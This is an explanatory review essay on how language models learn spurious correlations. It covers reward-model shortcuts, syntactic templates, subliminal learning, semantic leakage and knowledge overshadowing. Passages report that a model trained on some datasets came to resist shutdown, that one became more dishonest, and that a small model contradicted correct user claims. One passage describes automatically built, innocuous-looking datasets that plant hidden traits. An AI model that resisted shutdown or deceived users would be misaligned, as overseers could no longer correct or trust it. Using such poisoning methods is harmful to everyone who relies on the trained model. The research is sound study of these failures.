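The evidence on confident tone is less direct. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to get high scores from a reward model. This alone did not change the confidence the model stated in its answers, so the experiment does not show that raters reward a confident tone. When they added a penalty for length, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84,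 and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems.

Training probably teaches shortcuts because the cues overlap. Hedges make answers longer, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. Lamparth and colleagues found another overlap in 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing a personal conflict. In each case, Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A developer who rewards brevity might therefore also make a model agree with users more often.

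### Early tests with sentences

Before chatbots became popular, researchers looked for shortcuts mainly with natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS around three rules that often give the right answer but are invalid. The rules accept a hypothesis if all its words appear in the premise, if it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or if it is a complete clause within it. The first rule fails, for example, on the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer", which uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

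In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) included HANS in a larger collection, Shortcut Suite. GPT-4 had largely overcome the word-overlap rule and correctly answered every case where the rule gives the wrong answer. But its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added an obviously true phrase, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the right answer, but it contains "not", which often goes with contradictions in this kind of dataset. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 58.3%. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

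### Marcus's argument

For some critics, shortcuts reveal what language models are. Gary Marcus, in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, a post from December 2025, describes the models as "statistics without comprehension". Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of the technology. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Language models associate patterns without understanding them.
2. The patterns link words rather than concepts. A model that guesses that a man who likes yellow drives a school bus (an error that researchers call semantic leakage) has not even found a real correlation in the world.
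3. Such links produce errors that nobody would think to look for. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated names of birds, and it began to state facts as if it were living in the nineteenth century.
4. The list of such weaknesses is probably endless, so developers will never be able to patch them all.

He concludes that society should not depend on "giant, superficial correlation machines".

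The first step is hard to assess without a definition of comprehension. If comprehension means working out the rules of an unfamiliar situation and acting on them, there is now strong evidence that some models can do it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, where it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In the second setting, at its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. In its notes, it described the games in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were and which actions would move them.

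Astra also does well in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Links between words that often appear together do not easily explain either result. If no performance could show that a model understands what it is doing, then the objection that Astra lacks understanding does not help a user predict which answers will be wrong.

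ARC Prize does not claim the results show that Astra has general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In medicine, for example, a patient's notes may be incomplete, and the doctor may not have asked the right question.

Correlations can do more than the second step of the argument assumes. A model that has learned how "denies", "sudden" and "stiff neck" change the meaning of a whole message is still using statistical regularities, but good ones. In the smoking example, both cues were correlations. The model went wrong because it read the statement too poorly to rely on the better cue, and because the other cue had a different value in the clinic. The same kind of model would have given the right answer if it had read the statement better.

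A chatbot that can solve hard problems can still take shortcuts on easy ones. In early 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, but the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake.

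*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a 100-metre version of the question. Given only a short set of reasoning instructions, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials, and in all 100 of a second round. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials with one and in none with the other. The model could evidently solve the problem, but its success depended on text unrelated to cars. These tests predate GPT-6 Astra and do not show how it would answer.

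Shortcuts can also arise within a hard task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a mistaken theory of the rules because the level was forgiving. The second level required the real rule, which was to match and push shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. This failure had the form of a shortcut because the early success made a wrong rule look right. Astra's later scores show that newer models can avoid many such failures.

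Marcus's final step is partly correct. Developers cannot write a separate patch for every misleading cue, but they do not have to. Adding more smokers who do not use drugs to the training data would weaken the smoking cue, and improving the model's reading would weaken many cues at once, including ones nobody has listed. Showing that a correction has worked is much harder. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found none that reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature. A model also cannot learn from training alone that only 10% of a particular clinic's patients use drugs. Someone at the clinic has to supply that figure or check the model's answers against the clinic's records.

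## Experiments that plant a correlation and watch what the model learns

Chatbots' mistakes often look like shortcuts, but a mistake alone rarely reveals which part of the training caused it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The paper suggests that something in the form of the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they cannot see Anthropic's training examples.

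Searching a model's training data can help explain its behavior, but the search only finds another correlation. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. Murray and colleagues found about 2,000 uses of the word "elucidate" in its fine-tuning data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The formal wording is a plausible cause, but the coding examples also differ from the rest of the data in other ways that could explain the behavior.

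Changing the examples and training the model again gives much stronger evidence. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct false claims about inventions, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejected true claims, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of these corrections, or with more questions and proper answers about real inventors. Both changes made the model reject fewer true claims, and every version still rejected over 90% of the false ones. Since the researchers changed only the examples, the examples must have caused most of the difference.

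In a planting experiment, researchers invent a correlation that ordinary text does not contain and train a model on examples of it. They then break the correlation and see whether the model's answers change. The researchers know what the model could have learned from their examples, which nobody knows about a commercial chatbot. But an invented correlation is usually much more regular than a natural one, so these experiments are better at showing that models can learn spurious correlations than at showing how often they do.

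### A sentence pattern for every subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (September 2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues planted a link between subject matter and grammar. They used syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, the template for "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, name, past participle.

The researchers took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database derived from Wikipedia. The pairs fell into 17 categories, including countries, occupations and genres, each with its own sentence pattern. One sentence in the countries category was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed that the answer was a place. This produced 21,606 training examples about 10,225 subjects.

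The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, the generation before Olmo 3, on these sentences and then asked the models to supply the second name. They used the exact training wording and four rewordings. Three kept the sequence of parts of speech but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The fourth kept the meaning but changed the grammar. The researchers also swapped patterns between areas, for example by asking about a country in the pattern for genres. The table gives the share of correct answers from the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions.

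| Wording | Example from the pattern for countries | Area's own pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | 0.93 | 0.56 |
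| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, accuracy in the largest model fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the pattern came from another area. It fell from 0.92 to 0.51 in the middle model and from 0.93 to 0.42 in the smallest, so using a larger model did not prevent the drop. Accuracy fell similarly in versions of OLMo-2 without the earlier instruction training.

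The wrong answers suggest what the models had learned. In training, one pattern had appeared with categories, meaning the kind of thing something is. Asked about Tarn-et-Garonne, a part of France, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "France" when the question used the pattern for countries, but "river" when it used the pattern for categories.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the wording was so vague that the pattern was almost the only clue to which fact the researchers wanted. In one test they used the pattern for countries to ask what the United Kingdom was associated with. The model answered "England", which they marked wrong because the database paired the United Kingdom with London. Most people would accept either answer. The experiment shows convincingly that the models came to rely on the pattern, but users who want the name of a country will normally ask for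 a country, and that clear wording might well influence the model more than the grammar does.

Shaib and colleagues also conclude that grammar can override meaning, because scores were as high with antonyms as with synonyms. Their examples support this only partly. One antonym phrase, "lack a superficial detachment", is a double negative that means roughly the same as having a connection. Other antonym sentences do reverse the meaning, such as one in which the first name "rarely connects to" the second. But such a sentence has no obviously right ending, so the familiar name may be as good a guess as any.

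### Paris and the nonsense question

In the paper's main example, a trained model answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" The researchers then replaced every word except "Paris" with an unrelated word of the same part of speech. The result, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", makes no sense, but the model still answered "France". They interpreted this to mean that the model had recognised the grammar of a question about location and responded to that.

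A possible, more charitable explanation is that the model corrected the question as a person might. Someone who received this message might assume it was a garbled question about Paris and reply "France" as the most likely thing the sender wanted to know.

When ordinary words appeared in an unfamiliar pattern, the largest model's accuracy fell by more than half on the exact wording and from 0.84 to 0.50 on paraphrases. A learned link between grammar and subject can explain these drops, but repair cannot, because such sentences need less repair than nonsense and the models should have coped well with them.

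The three instruction-trained models answered nonsense questions made of random words correctly only 13% to 24% of the time when the words followed the area's own grammatical pattern, and 24% to 27% of the time when they followed another area's. If the grammar alone had triggered the answers, the models should have scored far higher with the area's own pattern. Shaib and colleagues list high scores on such questions as a sign of this kind of correlation. The answer about Paris was therefore untypical, and it could easily have come from the model repairing the question or from the strong association between the two names. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a second model on the same facts, with the patterns assigned at random, and asking it the same nonsense questions.

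### The same test on finished models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a public collection of training examples in which each task has its own fixed question templates. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in the template, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 on templates classed as familiar and 0.36 on the others. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 1.00 and 0.44. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

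The researchers call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on FlanV2. They could confirm this only for OLMo-2, whose accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48.

They also sorted the templates in a way that would produce some of the fall even if the model had learned no link between grammar and subject. They classed a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. The unfamiliar group therefore included templates that had led to a wrong answer for any reason, and a close rewording of one would probably lead to a wrong answer again.

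The study did not cover reasoning models, which now make up much of the market. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and might detect in those steps that a question is odd.

Murray and colleagues have firmer evidence that a prompt's style alone can change how a trained model answers, because they knew what Tülu 3 had been trained on and compared it with another model. In some of Tülu 3's training exercises, the model has to extract information from a passage and reply with a single word. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of these exercises, with headings such as "Context", but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and often left out the working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, hardly changed.

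### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

A careful reader of the training data could have noticed that each subject had its own grammar. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect that no reader could have found, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

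1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student in many different ways what its favourite animal is.

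Lecture notes from MIT describe a version in which the teacher loves owls and the student becomes much more likely to name the owl. In another version, a student whose teacher loves cats answers, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Training the student to imitate the lists adjusts parameters that also affect what it writes about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings that fit this account. In one, raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raised the probability of "087", and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. In the other, most of the effect came from a few positions in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would have produced different numbers.

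Subliminal learning differs from the smoking shortcut, where the misleading cue was in the notes that the model received. Here the numbers influence the student during training. A later question about its favourite animal can reveal that influence even though the question contains no numbers and looks ordinary.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. They explained this mathematically. If both models start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

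Later experiments have given conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. In one test with a Qwen model, a student whose teacher loved wolves named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when this instruction was the same as in training. Without the instruction, the figure was 13%, close to the original model's 9%. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

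*Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) disputes the last finding. With a suitable learning rate and up to a million examples, a liking for owls or dogs passed to the student even when training adjusted every parameter. The earlier failures seem to have come largely from the training settings. Feng's results don't affect the finding that the transfer depends on the standing instruction.

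In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran a larger test of whether teacher and student must come from the same model. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher without a favourite animal. Most of the work used Pythia, a family of small research models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of the students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A common starting point is not necessary, but the effect is usually very weak without it.

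Tang and colleagues also tested which features of the lists carry the preference. They counted how often the teacher began a reply with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order, yet they produced 40–92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the OLMo models. In some models, then, much of the hidden signal is a simple statistical feature of the data, like the count of apologies in the headache passages. Earlier researchers had removed most of the effect in larger chat models by shuffling the numbers, so the features that carry the preference probably vary from model to model.

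Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, so a trait could in principle spread this way without anyone noticing. But most of these experiments transferred a preference for an animal, a tree or a colour, which is very different from a tendency to give bad medical advice.

### Old names for birds

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the experiment with outdated bird names that Marcus cited. The planted feature was easy to see, but few people would have expected it to make a model answer questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century.

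One can see the result as a reasonable inference from odd data. Suppose that a 19th-century writer uses the old name for a bird 90% of the time and a modern writer uses it 10% of the time. Each old name multiplies the odds that the writer is from the 19th century by nine. Even if only one text in 1,000 comes from that century, five old names raise the probability to about 98%, provided that each name is independent evidence. A historian who found an undated page of such names would date it in much the same way, and would expect the author to have old-fashioned views on medicine too.

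Old bird names and old medicine do appear together in books, but that link fails when a user asks the fine-tuned model for medical advice today. The correlation is therefore spurious under the definition used for chatbots, even though the same inference would be sensible for a historian dating a text. The examples also fit a narrower lesson, which is to use old names for birds and answer everything else as before. A developer who wanted a guide to historical bird names would have intended that lesson, but the examples didn't rule out the broader one.

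Researchers have not agreed on why models sometimes learn the broader lesson. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions several proposals. One is that fine-tuning selects a persona, a character the model can already imitate. Others explain it by ordinary learning from the data or by the geometry of the model's internal calculations. Each theory implies a way to predict side effects, but only a few dozen examples were available to test the theories.

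Ye and colleagues automated the search for datasets that produce a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, while resembling ordinary training data and giving a reader little reason to expect the effect. Their software generated small datasets, most of them with about 150 questions and answers, and fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each. The search produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, and many of the datasets had the same effect on other models. Some of the effects may be small, because a dataset could qualify if as few as three test answers showed the behaviour. The total also doesn't show how common such datasets are in normal training, because the software searched for them deliberately.

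The researchers then tested whether people could predict the effects by reading the data. On 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers identified the resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model did so in 86%. Anyone able to add examples to a model's training data could exploit such side effects.

Such correlations also arise by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found only after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest, and it used what it had learned when it trained Opus 4.8.

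<!-- Note for the editor: S9 reprints the abstract and introduction of the Betley et al. paper that the research tool barred and said not to seek elsewhere, so this section does not use it. The bird-names account rests on S1 and the earlier sections, and the authors' own explanation is missing; the odds example is the writer's. -->

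## Irrelevant words in the question that steer the answer

The experiments with bird names and number lists planted a correlation by changing a model's training, but users can also trigger correlations a model has already learned just by mentioning an irrelevant detail. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave models unfinished sentences to complete. GPT-4o wrote that a person who liked yellow worked as a school bus driver, and that the favourite food of a man who liked koalas was eucalyptus leaves.

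Semantic leakage occurs when an irrelevant word in the prompt makes the answer more closely related to that word than one would expect in natural text. The word can influence the answer even through a meaning it doesn't have in the prompt. In one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and a day later she stayed at home because she had hurt some part of her body. When prompted to name the part, GPT-4o answered that it was her ankle.

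### Measuring the pull of a word

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts, each with a detail that has strong associations, such as a colour, an animal, a job or an idiom. They paired each one with a control prompt that left the detail out. For the koala prompt, the control was "His favourite food is". They then used software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, and compared both answers with the detail. Each pair gets a score:

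- 1 if the answer to the full prompt is closer to the detail than the control answer is
- 0 if the control answer is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If the detail has no effect, both answers are equally likely to be the closer one, and the Leak-Rate should be about 50%.

Here is the calculation for four made-up prompts, with made-up similarities in brackets:

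| Full prompt | Answer | Control answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes **yellow**. He works as a | taxi driver (0.41) | teacher (0.22) | 1 |
| She likes **whales**. She lives in a | house by the sea (0.48) | small flat (0.19) | 1 |
| He likes **snow**. His favourite drink is | coffee (0.24) | coffee (0.24) | 0.5 |
| Her name is **Rose**. Her brother plays the | drums (0.12) | guitar (0.15) | 0 |

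The scores add up to 2.5, so the Leak-Rate is 2.5 / 4 = 62.5%.

GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was 70%, 77% or 85%, depending on which of three similarity measures the researchers used. All 13 models they tested, three from OpenAI and ten versions of Meta's Llama, scored between 61% and 86%.

These figures don't measure how often the answers are wrong. In the made-up example, no answer is wrong, because nobody knows what the man's job is. A detail that has no effect would also score 50%, not zero. Suppose the detail always pulls the answer towards itself in some of the prompts and has no effect in the others. A Leak-Rate of 70% would then mean that it affects 40% of the prompts, and a rate of 85% would mean that it affects 70%. The score also doesn't measure the strength of the pull, so a tiny difference in similarity counts as much as a large one.

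Software can misjudge similarity, so two people who did not know the study's purpose repeated the comparison for two of the models. They could also answer that neither text was closer. For the largest Llama 3 model, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, somewhat below the software's 71–77% but still well above 50%. For GPT-4o, human judgements gave 71–78% on prompts in Chinese, in Hebrew and in mixtures of each with English.

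Leakage also appeared in longer answers. When asked for a recipe to use with a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, and for a white pan it suggested chicken alfredo, although a pan's color is no reason to choose a dish. A story about a child named Coral took place by the sea, with crabs, dolphins and a basket of shells, though a novelist might choose that setting on purpose.

### When the detail belongs to someone else

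One explanation for leakage is that the model builds a profile of the person. Someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus, and the model might give this too much weight. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation by giving the detail to a different person. In "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", for example, a profile of Michael should not include Henry's taste in animals.

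They ran 246 such prompts on nine models, alongside versions in which both sentences were about the same person. Every model's Leak-Rate stayed above 50% when the people differed, and four of the nine models leaked more in this case than when the person was the same. Leakage therefore does not depend on a profile of the person in question. The result is still consistent with models learning to keep to a theme. A writer who mentions koalas just before describing someone's dinner often means to connect the two, and the models' training text would reflect this.

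Chen and colleagues then looked for the same effect with gender. They collected 124 stereotypically male or female concepts, such as a hardware store, ballet or nursing, and placed them in a scene without connecting them to the person. One prompt was "Someone walked past a cosmetics store. The gender of the person is likely", and the control was "Someone was walking down the street". Across the female-associated concepts, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Chen and colleagues call this associative gender bias.

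In other prompts, the person shopped at the store or worked as a nurse. Averaged over male and female concepts, walking past or reading about something shifted the answers 73% as much as taking part in it. Most nurses are women, so working as a nurse is evidence of someone's sex, but reading a news story about a nurse is hardly any evidence. If the model used evidence well, the two would have shifted its answers by very different amounts. Bias tests that only describe the person would miss this effect, even though real requests, such as those to assess a job applicant, usually contain plenty of other text.

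In four of the models, the researchers also measured the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. Control sentences with neutral places, such as a coffee shop, shifted the probabilities slightly towards "she", while female-associated concepts shifted them several times as far. Eight of the nine were small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

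### Whether larger or better-trained models leak more

In every pair of Llama models that Gonen and colleagues compared, the version trained to follow instructions leaked more than the base model, although for one pair the difference was too small to be reliable. They suggest that this training rewards specific answers over generic ones, and that borrowing from the prompt can make an answer more specific. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 leaked less than the older GPT-3.5 on all three similarity measures. This contradicts Beeker's general conclusion, in the Northeastern University article *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, that more highly developed models leaked more.

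*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest usually leaked least, possibly because it tended to continue a sentence the same way whatever came before. For example, it wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green or orange. Leaking less for this reason doesn't make a model more reliable, because relevant words have little effect on its answers either. The 3-billion-parameter model had the highest Leak-Rate on the original prompts by one similarity measure and the lowest by another. Much of its high score came from repeating words in the prompt, such as putting tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing.

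Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, studied mood instead of subject matter. They put a cheerful, neutral or unhappy sentence before an unrelated, unfinished one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". They counted an answer as expression leakage if a sentiment classifier found more of the added mood in it than in the control answer. Unhappy sentences generally had more effect than cheerful ones.

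The mood of a prompt usually leaked less into the answers of larger models. Among the instruction-trained Llamas, the leakage rate on handwritten prompts fell from 73% in the smallest model to 65% in the largest. The effect of instruction training depended on the prompts. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it lowered the rate from 75% to 67% on handwritten prompts but raised it from 64% to 72% on prompts that software had assembled from web text.

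Köprü and colleagues also told the models to ignore anything irrelevant to the request, but this made no consistent difference. The rate for the largest Llama fell from 65% to 60% on the handwritten prompts and rose from 66% to 70% on the others. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that such instructions help. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow the instruction better.

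Together, the studies do not show that leakage consistently rises or falls with model size or training. Their results probably differ partly because the measurements give a low score both to a model that distinguishes relevant words from irrelevant ones and to a model that barely processes the words.

### Secrets that leak into stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether newer models can ignore a word when told to. They gave each model a secret word, such as "violin", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given secret word. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

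No story contained its secret word, but the subject often revealed it. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The reader chose correctly in 79% of comparisons for Llama 4, 78% for Opus 4.6, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 42% for GPT-5.4.

When given a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, most models wrote conspicuously about something else. Opus 4.6, hiding "patience", described a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. The reader now picked the right story only 25% of the time, so picking the other story would have been right 75% of the time. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to suppress a concept rarely named it, but their text stayed closer to it than text from prompts without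 the concept.

The secret leaked only when the task left the model enough choices in what to write. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Larger models also leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, but with the 70-billion-parameter model, the reader was right 84% of the time. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep better track of their instructions and write more varied stories, which gives the secret more chances to affect a choice.

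The percentages are less precise than they look because each model's 420 comparisons came from only 15 stories. A few revealing stories could change the result, and GPT-5.4's 42% may be due to chance. The figure for Opus fell to 63% when the secrets were 15 randomly drawn nouns. A secret word is also unusually prominent in a short prompt and might have less influence in a long conversation. Still, the confidential instructions that companies place ahead of a user's message could affect a chatbot's output in the same way.

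### Prompts that demand a guess

Stories and unfinished sentences have no right answers. One could therefore object that if a model has to name a man's job and the prompt gives no clue to it, any answer is arbitrary, and "school bus driver" is no worse than "teacher".

This is a good reason not to treat the Leak-Rate as a measure of harm, but it does not explain the results. If the models had ignored the detail, the Leak-Rate would have been about 50%. Their answers depended on the detail even though it should not have mattered, and a user with a serious question would want to know that.

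It is less clear how models would answer if they were given "cannot tell" as an explicit choice, because Gonen, Smilga, Köprü, Chen and their colleagues did not offer it. Chen and colleagues did count refusals and vague answers as neutral, so models could avoid guessing, and "female" answers still rose. But their prompts asked for the person's likely gender, and some told the model to answer without explanation, which encouraged a guess.

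Offering "cannot tell" as an answer would change the measurement. A model that gives this answer both with and without the detail would tie, scoring 0.5. If it did so on 80% of prompts and leaked on all the rest, its Leak-Rate would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. "Cannot tell" would also be the right answer, because someone who walks past a cosmetics store could be of either sex, and every "female" or "male" would be an unsupported guess. If such guesses rose from 20 in 100 without the store to 40 in 100 with it, mentioning the store would have caused 20 more errors per 100 answers.

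In many ordinary requests, the model doesn't have to guess or decline, because it can leave out the irrelevant detail. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this with chatbot memory, the facts about a user that the software saves and adds to later conversations. It paired questions with stored facts from unrelated parts of the user's life and used another model to judge whether those facts had distorted the answer. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%. In some of the worst cases, facts about the user's education turned up in answers about health.

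That figure comes from combinations that a search program found by looking for ones that made models fail. The researchers kept those that also made other models fail, and people then checked that each case was realistic. The study shows that leakage can occur without a forced guess, but not how often it does in everyday use.

### When a strong association hides the relevant detail

An irrelevant association does more damage when it displaces something that matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked an early OLMo model for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They call this knowledge overshadowing. If *A* and *B* are two conditions in a question and *y* is the answer, *A* overshadows *B* when

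*p*(*y* | *A*, *B*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *A*),

so that the model answers almost as if *B* were not there. Here "AI scientist" overshadowed "female".

To find the cause of such errors, researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one kind of statement was far more common than another. They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rarer question, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was correct. For questions about when events happened, this ratio was 46% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters when the common kind was ten times as frequent, and 71% when it was a hundred times as frequent. Every training statement was consistent with the invented facts, so the errors did not come from false examples.

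A follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial data and fitted the rate *R* to

*R* = α log(*P* / *P*₀),

where *P* is how many times as common the dominant statement is, and α and *P*₀ are constants. Each doubling of the imbalance thus adds about the same number of percentage points. Larger models were more prone to the error in both studies, though none had more than 13 billion parameters.

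In the car wash question, the short distance similarly outweighs the need to bring the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models. Driving is always the right answer, so the distance should make no difference. Six of the models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference changed with distance much as it did when they were asked about going for coffee, where distance does matter.

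Li and colleagues also tested leading models from early 2026 on 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one question of each pair, an unstated requirement decides the answer, while in the other a small edit removes that requirement, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that a person can carry. A model that understands the situation should change its answer. The table shows how often each model chose the option that the requirement calls for, such as taking the car.

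| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. The human result is somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same people's answers to select the questions.

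These models rarely missed the requirement, although questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. They more often acted on the requirement when it no longer applied. Opus 4.6 got every question right when the requirement applied, which would have put it first among the ten models tested, but it came fourth once the researchers also counted the edited versions.

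## Judgements about people from names, dialect and gender

A model that guesses someone is female because they walked past a cosmetics store does little harm, but in hiring, lending or the handling of complaints, the same kind of association can deprive a person of a job or money. The association often enters the decision through a proxy, a feature such as a name or dialect that stands in for another, such as ethnicity.

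A proxy can work even if nobody mentions the group. Suppose an employer has called back 12% of White applicants and 9% of equally qualified Black applicants, and a developer trains a screening model on those decisions. The developer deletes race from the data but keeps the names. If 90% of the applicants called Greg are White, 90% of those called Jamal are Black, and the name matters only through race, the callback rates are:

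- Greg: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 9% = 11.7%
- Jamal: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 9% = 9.3%

Training pulls the model's predictions towards these rates, so the model reproduces 2.4 percentage points of the original 3-point gap without being given anyone's race. Deleting the names as well would leave colleges, addresses and phrasing, which carry some of the same information. Developers don't train general-purpose chatbots on one employer's decisions, but the chatbots' training text also links names with groups and groups with traits.

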